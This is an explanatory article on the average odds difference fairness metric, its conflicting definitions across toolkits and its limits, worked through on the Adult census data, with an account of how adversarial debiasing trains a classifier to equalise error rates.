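# Average odds difference and the accuracy cost of equalising error rates with adversarial debiasing

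## Group error rates and the Adult income data

Average odds difference (AOD) measures group fairness in classifiers. For a classifier that makes yes-or-no predictions about people, it averages the gaps in error rates between two groups, such as women and men. Adversarial debiasing is a training method that aims to close those gaps. It trains a second model to predict each person's group from the classifier's output, and adjusts the classifier until those predictions get worse. The adjustment can also make the classifier less accurate. Researchers have often measured that loss of accuracy on Adult, a set of 1994 US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

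A binary classifier has two possible outputs. A lender might use one to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, or an employer to predict whether a candidate would do well in a job. One output is called positive. If it brings the person something good, such as the loan or an interview, it is also called the favourable label. Most classifiers first compute a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the estimated chance of a positive label. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, someone who scores 0.6 gets a yes and someone who scores 0.4 gets a no. Lowering the threshold produces more yeses, both correct and mistaken.

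The protected attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups. Researchers compare the unprivileged group, which they presume to be at a disadvantage, with the privileged group. When the protected attribute is sex in the Adult data, women are the unprivileged group and men are the privileged group.

### What Adult contains

The records come from the March 1994 Current Population Survey, a household survey by the US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Barry Becker extracted the records of people older than 16 who worked at least an hour a week and had more than $100 of income. He and Ronny Kohavi donated the dataset to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, whose page for it, *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 records with 14 features each.

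Those features are age, sex, race, native country, education (once as a category and once as a number), marital status, position in the household, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, capital gains, capital losses, and a census weight that many researchers drop. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports 3,620 records with at least one missing value. Deleting them leaves 45,222. Some researchers delete these records, some keep them, and some don't say, so different papers may use slightly different data. The full set has about two men for every woman (32,650 to 16,192).

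Each record also has a label, which is positive if the person's income was above $50,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) report in *Retiring Adult* that the median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of all incomes and the 89th percentile among women. The base rate, meaning the share of a group whose true label is positive, is therefore much higher for men (30%) than for women (11%), according to *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023).

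Adult is a research benchmark that Becker and Kohavi offered for comparing learning algorithms, and no one gets or loses a loan because of a classifier's prediction about a census respondent from 1994. By convention, the prediction "above $50,000" is called favourable so that the income label can stand in for a decision that would affect people. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), for instance, treat it as a substitute for a bank's credit scoring in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*.

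The Adult data suited fairness research because they are public, record sex and race, and have unequal base rates. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness and found that 118 used Adult, while the next most used dataset appeared in 81, though they call Adult's prediction task contrived. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) still describes Adult as arguably the most studied benchmark in machine learning.

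### Counting errors by group

A confusion matrix counts the people in each of the four combinations of a classifier's decision and the true label. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) gives one for each sex. The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The counts below are from the version without any fairness adjustment, tested on the 16,281 people in Adult's test set, whose records were not used in training.

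| | Predicted above $50,000 | Predicted $50,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Women who earn above $50,000 | 325 (true positives) | 265 (false negatives) |
| Women who earn $50,000 or less | 120 (false positives) | 4,711 (true negatives) |
| Men who earn above $50,000 | 2,062 (true positives) | 1,194 (false negatives) |
| Men who earn $50,000 or less | 697 (false positives) | 6,907 (true negatives) |

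Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, whether true positives or true negatives. The classifier's accuracy is 86.0% overall, 92.9% for women and 82.6% for men, so on this measure it works better for women.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive true label whom the classifier predicts positive. The classifier correctly identified 325 of the 590 women who earn above $50,000, a TPR of 55.1%, and 2,062 of the 3,256 men who do, a TPR of 63.3%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative true label whom the classifier predicts positive. It is 2.5% for women and 9.2% for men. Both differences favour men. High-earning men are more likely than high-earning women to correctly receive the favourable prediction, and lower-earning men are more likely than lower-earning women to receive it by mistake.

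By contrast, accuracy is higher for women because so few women in the data have a positive label. A classifier that gives nearly every woman a negative label will be right about nearly all of them. Ding and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own logistic regression, which was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate on women. They note that this is unusual, since models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

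A program that ignores every feature and always predicts "$50,000 or less" would classify 12,435 of the 16,281 people in the same test set correctly, or 76.4%. For women alone, it would be right 89.1% of the time. The logistic regression's overall accuracy of 86.0% is 9.6 percentage points above this baseline, so losing one percentage point of accuracy removes about a tenth of the gain.

Other algorithms have accuracies in the same narrow range. The data's documentation file, *uci census codebook*, lists the error rates of 16 learning algorithms from the 1990s on the cleaned records. Their accuracies range from 78.6% to just under 86%, compared with about 75% for always predicting the more common class.

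Accuracy is also a weak measure because it can stay high when a classifier treats one group unfairly. If the logistic regression were altered to predict negative for every woman, with its predictions for men unchanged, it would misclassify all 325 high-earning women it used to find but correctly classify the 120 women it used to flag by mistake. Overall accuracy would fall only from 86.0% to 84.8%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the TPR and the true negative rate (the share of people with a negative label whom the classifier predicts negative). It gives both classes equal weight, so it is harder to score well by mostly predicting negative. The program that always predicts negative has a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the logistic regression about 78%.

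### Three criteria for equal treatment

Fairness criteria express the intuition of equal treatment as equations between such rates. Y is the true label and Ŷ is the classifier's decision, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. A is the protected attribute, with 0 for the unprivileged group and 1 for the privileged group. P(E | C) is the probability of E among the people who meet condition C.

Demographic parity is the oldest and simplest of the three criteria that matter here:

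P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

A lender meets demographic parity by approving the same share of each group, and an employer by inviting the same share of each group to interview. The criterion does not depend on the true labels. The logistic regression in the table is far from meeting it, with positive predictions for 8.2% of women and 25.4% of men.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) builds on earlier work to raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could choose applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still comply as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Second, when base rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier. On Adult, a perfect classifier would give the favourable prediction to 11% of women and 30% of men.

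They proposed comparing people who have the same true label instead. Equalised odds requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1 the equation makes the TPR the same in both groups, and with y = 0 it does the same for the FPR. Equal opportunity is weaker and keeps only the first half:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equal opportunity requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to, but it allows that chance to differ between groups for applicants who would default. Equalised odds requires the chance to be equal across groups for applicants who would default as well.

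A perfect classifier satisfies both criteria whatever the base rates. Hardt and his co-authors consider this the criteria's main advantage over demographic parity. Both criteria treat the recorded label as the truth, though Hardt and his co-authors warn that the label may be measured unreliably or with bias.

A useless classifier can also satisfy the three criteria. The program that always predicts low income has a TPR and an FPR of zero for both women and men, so it meets them all exactly, with 76.4% accuracy. Fairness figures therefore mean little without a measure of performance.

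Hardt and colleagues calculated what each criterion would cost an imagined lender, using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. The lender profits from people whose chance of default is below 18%. With one threshold for everybody, it would earn 99.3% of the maximum possible profit. Equal opportunity, which needs a separate threshold for each group, would earn 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. No single threshold per group could achieve equalised odds, so Hardt and colleagues used two for each group and approved people between them at random with a fixed probability. The amounts depend on those scores and on that lender's margins, but they show that the choice of criterion can considerably affect the cost.

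### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Removing sex or race from the data does not stop the classifier from using that information, because other features also carry it. In Adult, the feature for position in the household includes the values "Husband" and "Wife", which directly reveal the sex of many people, and occupation and working hours give weaker evidence of it for others.

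Besse and colleagues trained three kinds of model on Adult with and without the sex column. Removing the column barely changed accuracy or the ratio between women's and men's rates of positive prediction. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) also reports the same accuracy on Adult after dropping sex. Models can retain information about other deleted attributes too. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), the researchers left marital status out of the training data, but the resulting classifier contained a strong substitute for it, built from the household feature.

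The ratio that Besse's team measured concerns demographic parity, but error rates can also differ between groups. The lender that uses one threshold for everybody ignores race, yet in the credit data black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would not default. This violates equal opportunity, and therefore equalised odds.

An artificial example from Zhang and colleagues suggests that deleting the group from a model's inputs can even hinder demographic parity. They assigned each person to group 0 or group 1 at random, along with a hidden quantity that is one unit higher, on average, in group 1. The label depends on the hidden quantity plus noise. The model gets two inputs, the group and a noisy measurement of the hidden quantity. Ordinary logistic regression puts a weight of about 0.7 on each. If the group is deleted, the model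 still relies on the measurement, which is higher on average in group 1. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the model to meet demographic parity, it put a weight of 0.6 on the measurement and −0.6 on the group, which subtracts the one-unit average difference between the groups. A model that doesn't receive the group as an input cannot make that subtraction.

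## How average odds difference is calculated and what it misses

Two groups' error rates almost never match exactly, and a classifier can miss equalised odds by a little or by a lot. AOD is meant to express the size of the miss as one number. Its usual definition comes from AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), IBM's open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness in classifiers. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, define AOD as the mean of the difference in FPR and the difference in TPR. With 0 for the unprivileged group and 1 for the privileged group, the formula in the AIF360 documentation is

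AOD = ½ × [(FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (TPR₀ − TPR₁)]

Each difference is negative when the unprivileged group has the lower rate. AOD ranges from −1, when the classifier gives the favourable prediction to everyone in the privileged group and nobody in the unprivileged group, to 1 in the reverse case. A negative AOD means that the unprivileged group gets the favourable prediction less often, averaging equally over people with a positive label and people with a negative one, and a positive AOD means the opposite. AOD is zero when the two differences sum to zero.

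The logistic regression that Zhang and colleagues trained on Adult without fairness adjustment has an FPR of 0.0248 for women and 0.0917 for men, a gap of −0.067. Its TPR is 0.5508 for women and 0.6333 for men, a gap of −0.082. The mean of the two gaps is −0.075. Both gaps favour men, so the sign of the mean is easy to interpret here.

The sign of the average odds difference (AOD) shows which group gets more favourable predictions, but some of those predictions may be mistakes. The documentation for *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff*, a function in Holistic AI's toolkit, describes negative values as bias against the first group and gives an example with ten invented people. The classifier is right about all four people in the first group. In the second group, it misses one of the three people with a positive label and wrongly gives a positive prediction to all three with a negative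 label. The AOD is −0.33, which would count as bias against the first group, even though every prediction for that group is correct.

### When opposite gaps cancel

Suppose a lender's classifier has these rates:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR (approved among those who would repay) | 60% | 80% | −0.20 |
| FPR (approved among those who would default) | 30% | 10% | +0.20 |

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants of each sex who would repay and 100 who would default. It approves 90 women and 90 men, but it turns away 40 of the women who would repay and only 20 of the men. It also lends to 30 women who would default and only 10 men. The classifier is much worse at judging women, yet AOD is 0 because the differences in true and false positive rates cancel out. The AIF360 documentation states that a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds". Equalised odds does guarantee an AOD of 0,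 but the converse is false, as this example shows.

The maintainers of Fairlearn, Microsoft's fairness toolkit, encountered this cancellation when a contributor offered to add AOD. In the discussion, Fairlearn's *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, one reviewer noticed that AIF360 lets the two differences cancel, whereas the proposed code took absolute values before averaging. Another was "very surprised" by AIF360's choice and asked whether the whole point of looking at FPR and TPR separately was to avoid such cancellation. The contributor didn't think AOD was especially revealing either, and had proposed it because people discuss it, perhaps because AIF360 includes it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* also lists cancellation among the metric's limitations.

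Because TPR and FPR gaps can cancel, bringing AOD to zero can either raise or lower accuracy. If the unmodified Adult model correctly identified 88 more high-earning women and its other predictions stayed the same, women's TPR would rise to 70.0%. The TPR gap would become +0.067 and offset the FPR gap of −0.067, so AOD would be zero, and overall accuracy would rise from 86.0% to 86.6%. If the model instead wrongly gave the favourable prediction to 721 more lower-earning women, their FPR would rise to 17.4%. AOD would again be zero, but accuracy would fall to 81.6%. Neither altered model would satisfy equalised odds.

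This risk is practical because some software uses AOD as a target. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a post-processing method in AIF360 that changes uncertain predictions and can use AOD to guide the changes. Optimising only the signed average does not favour two small gaps over two large ones that cancel.

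### Different formulas with the same name

Chen and colleagues print a different formula under the name AOD. They make each gap positive before averaging:

½ × (|FPR₀ − FPR₁| + |TPR₀ − TPR₁|)

This is the average absolute odds difference. It runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only when both gaps are zero. AIF360 offers it as a separate function called "average odds error". IBM's commercial documentation also lists it separately, in *Average absolute odds difference metric*.

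*Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) takes the absolute value only after adding the gaps together. This discards the sign but still lets the gaps cancel, so the invented lender would score 0.

Fidelity's open-source fairness library, Jurity, has a third variant. The formula for "Average Odds" in its documentation, Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, subtracts the second group's FPR from the first's but the first group's TPR from the second's:

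½ × [(FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (TPR₁ − TPR₀)]

With women as the first group, the unmodified Adult model scores 0.008 on this formula, which makes it look almost perfectly fair even though its AOD is −0.075. The score is close to zero because two gaps that both favour men nearly cancel.

The reversal may come from describing AOD as an average of error-rate gaps. The FPR is an error rate, but the TPR is a success rate. Its matching error rate is the false negative rate, 1 minus the TPR, so the gap in false negative rates has the opposite sign to the TPR gap. Averaging the FPR gap and the false negative rate gap gives Jurity's formula. IBM's documentation mixes the two ideas. Its July 2025 page *Average odds difference metric* describes a difference in false positive and false negative rates, and gives the range as 0 to 1 while explaining what values below 0 mean. IBM's *Watson OpenScale fairness metrics*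 prints AIF360's formula but describes the result as the percentage of transactions that the model scored incorrectly, which is a third quantity.

The word "odds" is a misnomer. In statistics, the odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds that the Adult model correctly identifies a high-earning woman are 325 to 265, or 1.23, and for a high-earning man they are 2,062 to 1,194, or 1.73. AOD uses probabilities rather than these ratios. One Fairlearn maintainer objected to the name for this reason, and another replied that whoever named equalised odds was to blame.

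Fairlearn's maintainers added an option to their existing function instead of creating a new one called AOD. By default, the function reports the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, both taken as absolute values. With the new option, it reports their mean, which for two groups is the average absolute odds difference. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) also uses separate metrics for the maximum and the absolute mean.

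The table applies each formula to the Adult model and to the invented lender.

| Version | Where it appears | Adult model | Invented lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | AIF360 | −0.075 | 0 |
| Signed mean with its sign removed | *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* | 0.075 | 0 |
| Absolute mean | Chen and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| Mean with the TPR term reversed | Fidelity | 0.008 | 0.20 |
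| Worst-case gap | Fairlearn | 0.082 | 0.20 |

### What each version measures

A little algebra shows that these formulas answer different questions. Start with the signed mean. If a share p of a group has a positive label, the share of the group that gets a positive prediction is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

When a group's base rate p is ½, its positive prediction rate is (TPR + FPR) / 2. Subtracting the privileged group's value from the unprivileged group's gives the AIF360 formula. Signed AOD is therefore the difference in positive prediction rates that we would see if both groups had a base rate of 50% and the classifier kept its current TPR and FPR for each group.

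At that hypothetical base rate, the Adult model would give the favourable prediction to 28.8% of women and 36.2% of men, a gap of 7.5 percentage points before rounding. The actual gap is 17.2 points because a much smaller share of women than men in the data have a positive label. Signed AOD is therefore similar to demographic parity with the difference in base rates removed. Both count positive predictions whether they are right or wrong, so a group's extra false positives can offset its missing true positives.

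Jurity's version compares how well the classifier does on each group. Balanced accuracy averages the TPR and the true negative rate, which is 1 − FPR, so for each group

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TPR + 1 − FPR)

Subtracting the unprivileged group's balanced accuracy from the privileged group's gives ½ × [(TPR₁ − TPR₀) + (FPR₀ − FPR₁)], which is Jurity's formula. On Adult, balanced accuracy is 76.3% for women and 77.1% for men. The model separates high earners from the rest about equally well in both sexes, but it predicts a high income more readily for men. The invented lender's classifier approves men and women equally readily, but it is much less accurate for women, whose balanced accuracy is 65% against 85% for men.

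The absolute mean equals whichever of these two quantities is larger in size:

½ × (|FPR gap| + |TPR gap|) = the larger of |signed AOD| and |gap in balanced accuracy|

Signed AOD is half the sum of the FPR and TPR gaps, and the gap in balanced accuracy is half their difference. If the two gaps have the same sign, signed AOD equals the absolute mean in size, and the gap in balanced accuracy is no larger. If they have opposite signs, the gap in balanced accuracy equals the absolute mean in size instead. The absolute mean is 0.075 on Adult because the model gives positive predictions more readily to one group, and 0.20 for the lender because the model is less accurate for one group. Readers can't tell from the absolute mean alone which of these problems a model has.

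Reporting the signed AOD together with the gap in balanced accuracy avoids this ambiguity, because readers can then recover both the FPR gap, which is their sum, and the TPR gap, which is signed AOD minus the gap in balanced accuracy. The absolute values of signed AOD and the balanced accuracy gap add up to Fairlearn's worst-case gap. On Adult, these values are 0.075 and 0.008, which sum to 0.082 before rounding.

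### What equal weighting assumes

All the averaged versions weight the TPR gap and the FPR gap equally, regardless of how many people each gap is calculated from. Adult's test set has 3,846 people with a positive label and 12,435 with a negative one. The imbalance is greater among women, with 590 high earners and 4,831 others. Changing the prediction for one high-earning woman therefore moves AOD by 0.00085, about eight times as much as changing it for one lower-earning woman.

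Equal weights suit cases where unequal treatment of deserving people matters as much as unequal treatment of undeserving people. The contributor to Fairlearn similarly described the metric as a choice for people who don't care more about one rate than the other. The credit-scoring paper points out that both rates affect a lender's profit, since the TPR concerns customers who repay and the FPR concerns customers who don't. But a lender may well care more about one rate, because an unpaid loan usually costs more than turning away a good customer. Applicants who would have repaid also have a stronger complaint about being refused than applicants who would have defaulted. That argument favours equal opportunity, which leaves out the FPR gap.

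One could also weight the two gaps by the share of people with each label. This changes little for the unmodified Adult model because its two gaps are of similar size. The overall base rate in the test set is 23.6%, and using that as the weight on the TPR gap gives −0.071 instead of −0.075. The weighting matters much more when one gap is large and the other is close to zero.

### The rule that 0.1 is close enough

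Many users of AOD treat any value between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair. Holistic AI's documentation calls this range acceptable. *Fair Enough* (2021) attributes the same range to AIF360 for every metric whose ideal value is 0. The credit-scoring paper adopts it "for practical reasons". *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes hand-picked thresholds like this as arbitrary.

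The unmodified Adult model, which Zhang and colleagues set out to make fairer, already passes this rule with an average odds difference of −0.075. It would still pass if it correctly identified 29 fewer of the 590 high-earning women, which would lower their TPR from 55.1% to 50.2% while men's stayed at 63.3%. The invented lender also passes, with an average odds difference of 0.

One reason for the easy pass is that false positives are rare on Adult. The model's FPRs for women and men differ by less than 7 percentage points, but the rate for men is 3.7 times the rate for women. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, show that a small difference puts almost no limit on the ratio. In their example, FPRs of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by 0.01, yet one group gets false positives at twice the rate of the other. They prove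 that a limit on the ratio also limits the difference, and recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. When they asked five sets of authors who had used one of the two approaches in training, all five had chosen differences simply because earlier papers had.

Ratios become unstable when both rates are near zero, because a handful of people can double one of them. But a cut-off of 0.1 for the difference means something quite different for a rate of 5% than for a rate of 60%, and AOD averages the gap in false positive rates, which are often low, with the gap in true positive rates, which are often much higher.

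Whether a model trained on Adult without debiasing passes or fails also depends on the classifier used. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) reports an AOD for sex of −0.151, averaged over ten repetitions, for a baseline classifier with a balanced accuracy of 81.7%. This AOD fails the rule and is twice as far from zero as that of Zhang and colleagues' model, which has a balanced accuracy of about 78%. A method that halves AOD may therefore start from a very different AOD in one paper than in another.

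### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and a different sample of people would give a somewhat different AOD even if the classifier stayed the same. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For a rate r measured on n people, it is the square root of r(1 − r)/n. The four rates in AOD come from four separate sets of people, so their squared standard errors add up, and the ½ in front of the formula halves the result:

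standard error of AOD = ½ × √(sum of r(1 − r)/n over the four rates)

For the unmodified Adult model the four parts are:

| Rate | People | Value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, women | 590 | 0.551 | 0.0205 |
| TPR, men | 3,256 | 0.633 | 0.0084 |
| FPR, women | 4,831 | 0.025 | 0.0022 |
| FPR, men | 7,604 | 0.092 | 0.0033 |

The result is about 0.011. The 590 high-earning women make up less than 4% of the test set but account for 83% of the squared error, so testing on more men would hardly reduce the error.

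A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −0.097 to −0.053. It lies entirely within the range that the 0.1 rule accepts and entirely below zero, so the model passes the rule even though chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. Jurity's version has the same standard error, because reversing a term's sign does not change its variation, and its value of 0.008 could easily arise by chance.

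Ferrara and colleagues propose replacing the fixed threshold with a significance test. They prove that large-sample confidence intervals are valid for demographic parity gaps, and extend the proof to other metrics built from the confusion matrix. They also trained a classifier on 20 random splits of the Adult dataset and compared rates of positive prediction across subgroups defined by race, age and sex. A threshold of 0.1 flagged unfairness in one subgroup where the test showed too little evidence for it, and missed a clear disparity that the test detected in a larger subgroup. But the test shows only whether a gap is likely to be real. With enough data it will detect a gap too small to matter, so someone still has to decide how large a gap is tolerable.

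Another problem with the absolute mean is that noise can only push it up from zero. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove this upward bias for several summaries of group differences and find it by simulation in others. By the same reasoning, a classifier with no true gap in either rate, and with the standard errors in the table for its four rates, would still score about 0.010 on average on this test set. Very low absolute scores are therefore hard to tell apart from perfect equality.

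These standard errors describe one trained model. Retraining on different data, or from a different random starting point, can produce a model with a different AOD, and the interval does not include that variation.

### More than two groups

The signed formula can compare only one unprivileged group with one privileged group. Lum and colleagues observe that most of AIF360's group metrics share this limit. The Adult dataset has five racial categories, and researchers often merge four of them to compare white people with everyone else. AOD can then be near zero even if the classifier favours one merged category and disfavours another, because merging averages their rates.

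A researcher can instead calculate an AOD for each group against a common reference group, which keeps the signs but produces several numbers. Fairlearn produces a single number by subtracting the smallest TPR of any group from the largest, doing the same for the FPR, and reporting the larger result. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) defines its equalised odds difference equivalently, as the largest gap over all pairs of groups and both labels. Fairlearn can also report the mean of the TPR and FPR gaps, but these may come from different pairs of groups, in which case the mean doesn't describe any actual pair.

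Small groups make these measurements less reliable. In Adult, some combinations of race and sex contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one. The largest gap among many noisy rates tends to be large even when the true rates are equal. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier with 87.3% accuracy on Adult and measured how much its TPR varied between five racial groups and between eight age groups. The usual calculation showed significant variation in both cases, but after they corrected for sampling noise, both intervals included zero.

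### How to report it

Several formulas share the name "average odds difference" (AOD), so a report that gives an AOD value needs to state the formula, the direction of subtraction and how the two groups are defined. Without these details, a value of 0.05 might mean that women receive more favourable predictions, that the classifier is more accurate for men, or only that the two groups' error rates differ in some way.

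Reports of AOD should also give the two gaps separately. One of the Fairlearn reviewers recommended this in the discussion of AOD because it makes trade-offs between the two rates explicit. Giving each group's rates is better still, since readers can then calculate ratios and see whether a gap closed because the unprivileged group's rate rose or because the privileged group's fell. AOD cannot distinguish these cases, which affect different people. Overall accuracy and balanced accuracy should appear next to the fairness figures, since a useless classifier can also have an AOD of zero.

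Choosing the metric before seeing the results also matters. Ferrara and colleagues warn that an auditor can hide a real bias by picking whichever metric looks best, and they ask practitioners to report every metric they tested. With the unmodified Adult model, an auditor could quote 0.008 to reassure readers or the ratio of 3.7 to alarm them.

Publishing the number of people in each cell of each group's confusion matrix addresses most of these difficulties, including the sampling error. Zhang and colleagues did not calculate an AOD, but they published those eight counts, from which readers can calculate every version of it.

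## How adversarial debiasing trains a classifier

Ordinary training cannot lower AOD directly because it is guided by how tiny changes to a model's weights affect the result. AOD is calculated from the model's decisions, and a tiny change in the weights usually alters none of them. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by training the classifier, which they call the predictor, against a second model, the adversary. If the adversary guesses people's groups better with the predictor's score than without it, the score carries information about the group, and training adjusts the predictor to remove that information. The idea of training two networks with competing goals comes from earlier work on generating realistic pictures.

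### One training step

The predictor takes a person's features and produces a score q between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the label is positive. The adversary receives q but not the features. For some criteria, it also receives the true label. It then estimates the chance that the person belongs to the privileged group.

Each model has a loss, a number that is high when its estimates are bad. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual choice is cross-entropy:

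loss = −ln(the probability that the model gave to the true answer)

Suppose the predictor gives a score of 0.3 to a woman who earns above $50,000. Its loss for her is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. The adversary then gives a probability of 0.8 that she is a man and 0.2 that she is a woman, so its loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Averaging these losses over many people gives the predictor's loss L_P and the adversary's loss L_A.

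Training updates both models on small batches of data. Each update moves the adversary's weights in the direction that lowers L_A, and the predictor's weights in a direction meant to lower L_P and raise L_A. Over thousands of steps, the adversary gets better at using any information about the group that remains in the predictor's scores, and the scores come to contain less of it. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) describes the two updates as alternating, while AIF360 runs both in a single call on the same batch.

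The adversary is used only during training. Training requires each person's group label, but the finished predictor needs it only if group is one of its inputs. Zhang and colleagues usually include it, though they say this isn't strictly necessary.

### How the adversary's inputs select the criterion

The same procedure can aim at any of the three fairness criteria. Only the adversary's inputs or its training data change:

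| Criterion | What the adversary receives | Whose records it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Score | Everyone's |
| Equalised odds | Score and true label | Everyone's |
| Equal opportunity | Score | People with a positive label |

If the adversary receives only the classifier's score, it can use any link between score and group to predict the group, even one that comes entirely from different base rates. A perfect classifier for the Adult dataset would help it a great deal, because 85% of the high earners in the test set are men, compared with 61% of everyone else.

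When the adversary is also given the true label, it can predict from the label alone that a high earner is probably a man. The score then improves its prediction only if it contains more information about sex among people with the same label. Equalised odds requires that the score contain no such information. For equal opportunity, everyone in the adversary's training data has the same label, so the adversary doesn't need it as an input.

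Other researchers attach the adversary to a hidden layer of the predictor instead of its final score (e.g. Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*).

### The predictor's update

The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Ordinary training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, so the loss falls. Write W for the predictor's weights, g for the gradient of L_P and h for the gradient of L_A, both taken with respect to W. The rule is

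W ← W − η × (g − proj_h g − αh)

where η is the step size and α is the adversary weight. The projection, proj_h g, is the part of g that lies along h:

proj_h g = (g · h / h · h) × h

The first term, g, makes the predictions more accurate. The middle term removes the part of g that would change the adversary's loss. The last term, −αh, raises the adversary's loss.

A predictor with two weights, where g = (2, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.1, shows why the middle term matters. The changes below are for a very small step, in multiples of η.

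| Rule | Movement of the weights | Change in L_P | Change in L_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | (−2, −1) | −5 | −2 |
| g − αh | (−1.9, −1) | −4.8 | −1.9 |
| g − proj_h g − αh | (0.1, −1) | −0.8 | +0.1 |

Under the second rule the adversary's loss still falls, because the accuracy gain from moving the first weight far outweighs the small push the other way. The predictor becomes more accurate by revealing more about the group. The full rule prevents this, and the adversary's loss rises by α times the squared length of h, but in this example the predictor's loss falls by 0.8 instead of 5.

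The projection also prevents training from stopping at a compromise where g = αh, which would leave some information about the group in the scores. The two parts of the update that remain after the projection are at right angles, so they cannot cancel, and the update can shrink to zero only if h does too, whatever positive value α has. In theory, then, α affects how fast the group information is removed more than how much of it remains. But training is noisy and stops after a limited number of steps, so the value of α matters a good deal in practice.

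The projection always removes the part of g along h, so it sometimes discards a change that would have lowered the predictor's loss while raising the adversary's. The guarantee that the predictor never helps the adversary holds only for small, plain gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues trained their models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to its recent gradients and can turn the step back towards a direction that helps the adversary.

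### A worked example

The artificial example described earlier, in which the debiased model puts a negative weight on the group, is simple enough to check by hand. The group is r, and u is the model's noisy measurement of a hidden quantity. That quantity averages 0 in group 0, and the label is positive when a second noisy measurement of it is above zero.

The ordinary model's score is about σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights are equal because the best estimate of the hidden quantity is halfway between the measurement and the group's average. It is halfway because the noise in u is as large as the natural spread of the hidden quantity within a group.

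Zhang and colleagues used another logistic model as the adversary. The debiased predictor was about σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6), which equals σ(0.6(u − r) + 0.6). The distribution of u − r is the same in both groups, so the distribution of the score is too, and any threshold would satisfy demographic parity.

The rounded weights are enough to calculate what the change does to decisions at a threshold of 0.5, with group 0 as the unprivileged group:

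| | Ordinary model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, group 0 | 50% | 76% |
| Positive predictions, group 1 | 92% | 76% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 69% |
| AOD | −0.38 | +0.08 |

The true base rates are 50% and 76%, so the ordinary model exaggerates the difference between the groups. The debiased model equalises the positive prediction rates but loses about three percentage points of accuracy. It doesn't satisfy equalised odds. Its AOD is now slightly positive, so among people with the same label, those in group 0 are somewhat more likely to get a positive prediction. This is expected when a model is trained for demographic parity and the base rates differ.

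### What the guarantee requires

Zhang and colleagues prove that the method achieves the chosen criterion under certain conditions. The proof uses entropy, which here is the lowest average loss any guesser could achieve when predicting a person's group A. H(A) is this loss when the guesser knows only how common each group is. H(A | Y) is the loss when the guesser also knows the label Y, and H(A | q, Y) is the loss when the guesser knows the score q as well.

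Extra information can never raise the lowest achievable loss, so H(A | q, Y) is at most H(A | Y). The two are equal only if the score is independent of the group among people with the same label, which is the condition for equalised odds. So if the best possible adversary that receives the score and the label cannot get its loss below H(A | Y), the predictor must satisfy equalised odds. The same argument applies to demographic parity, with H(A | q) and H(A) instead.

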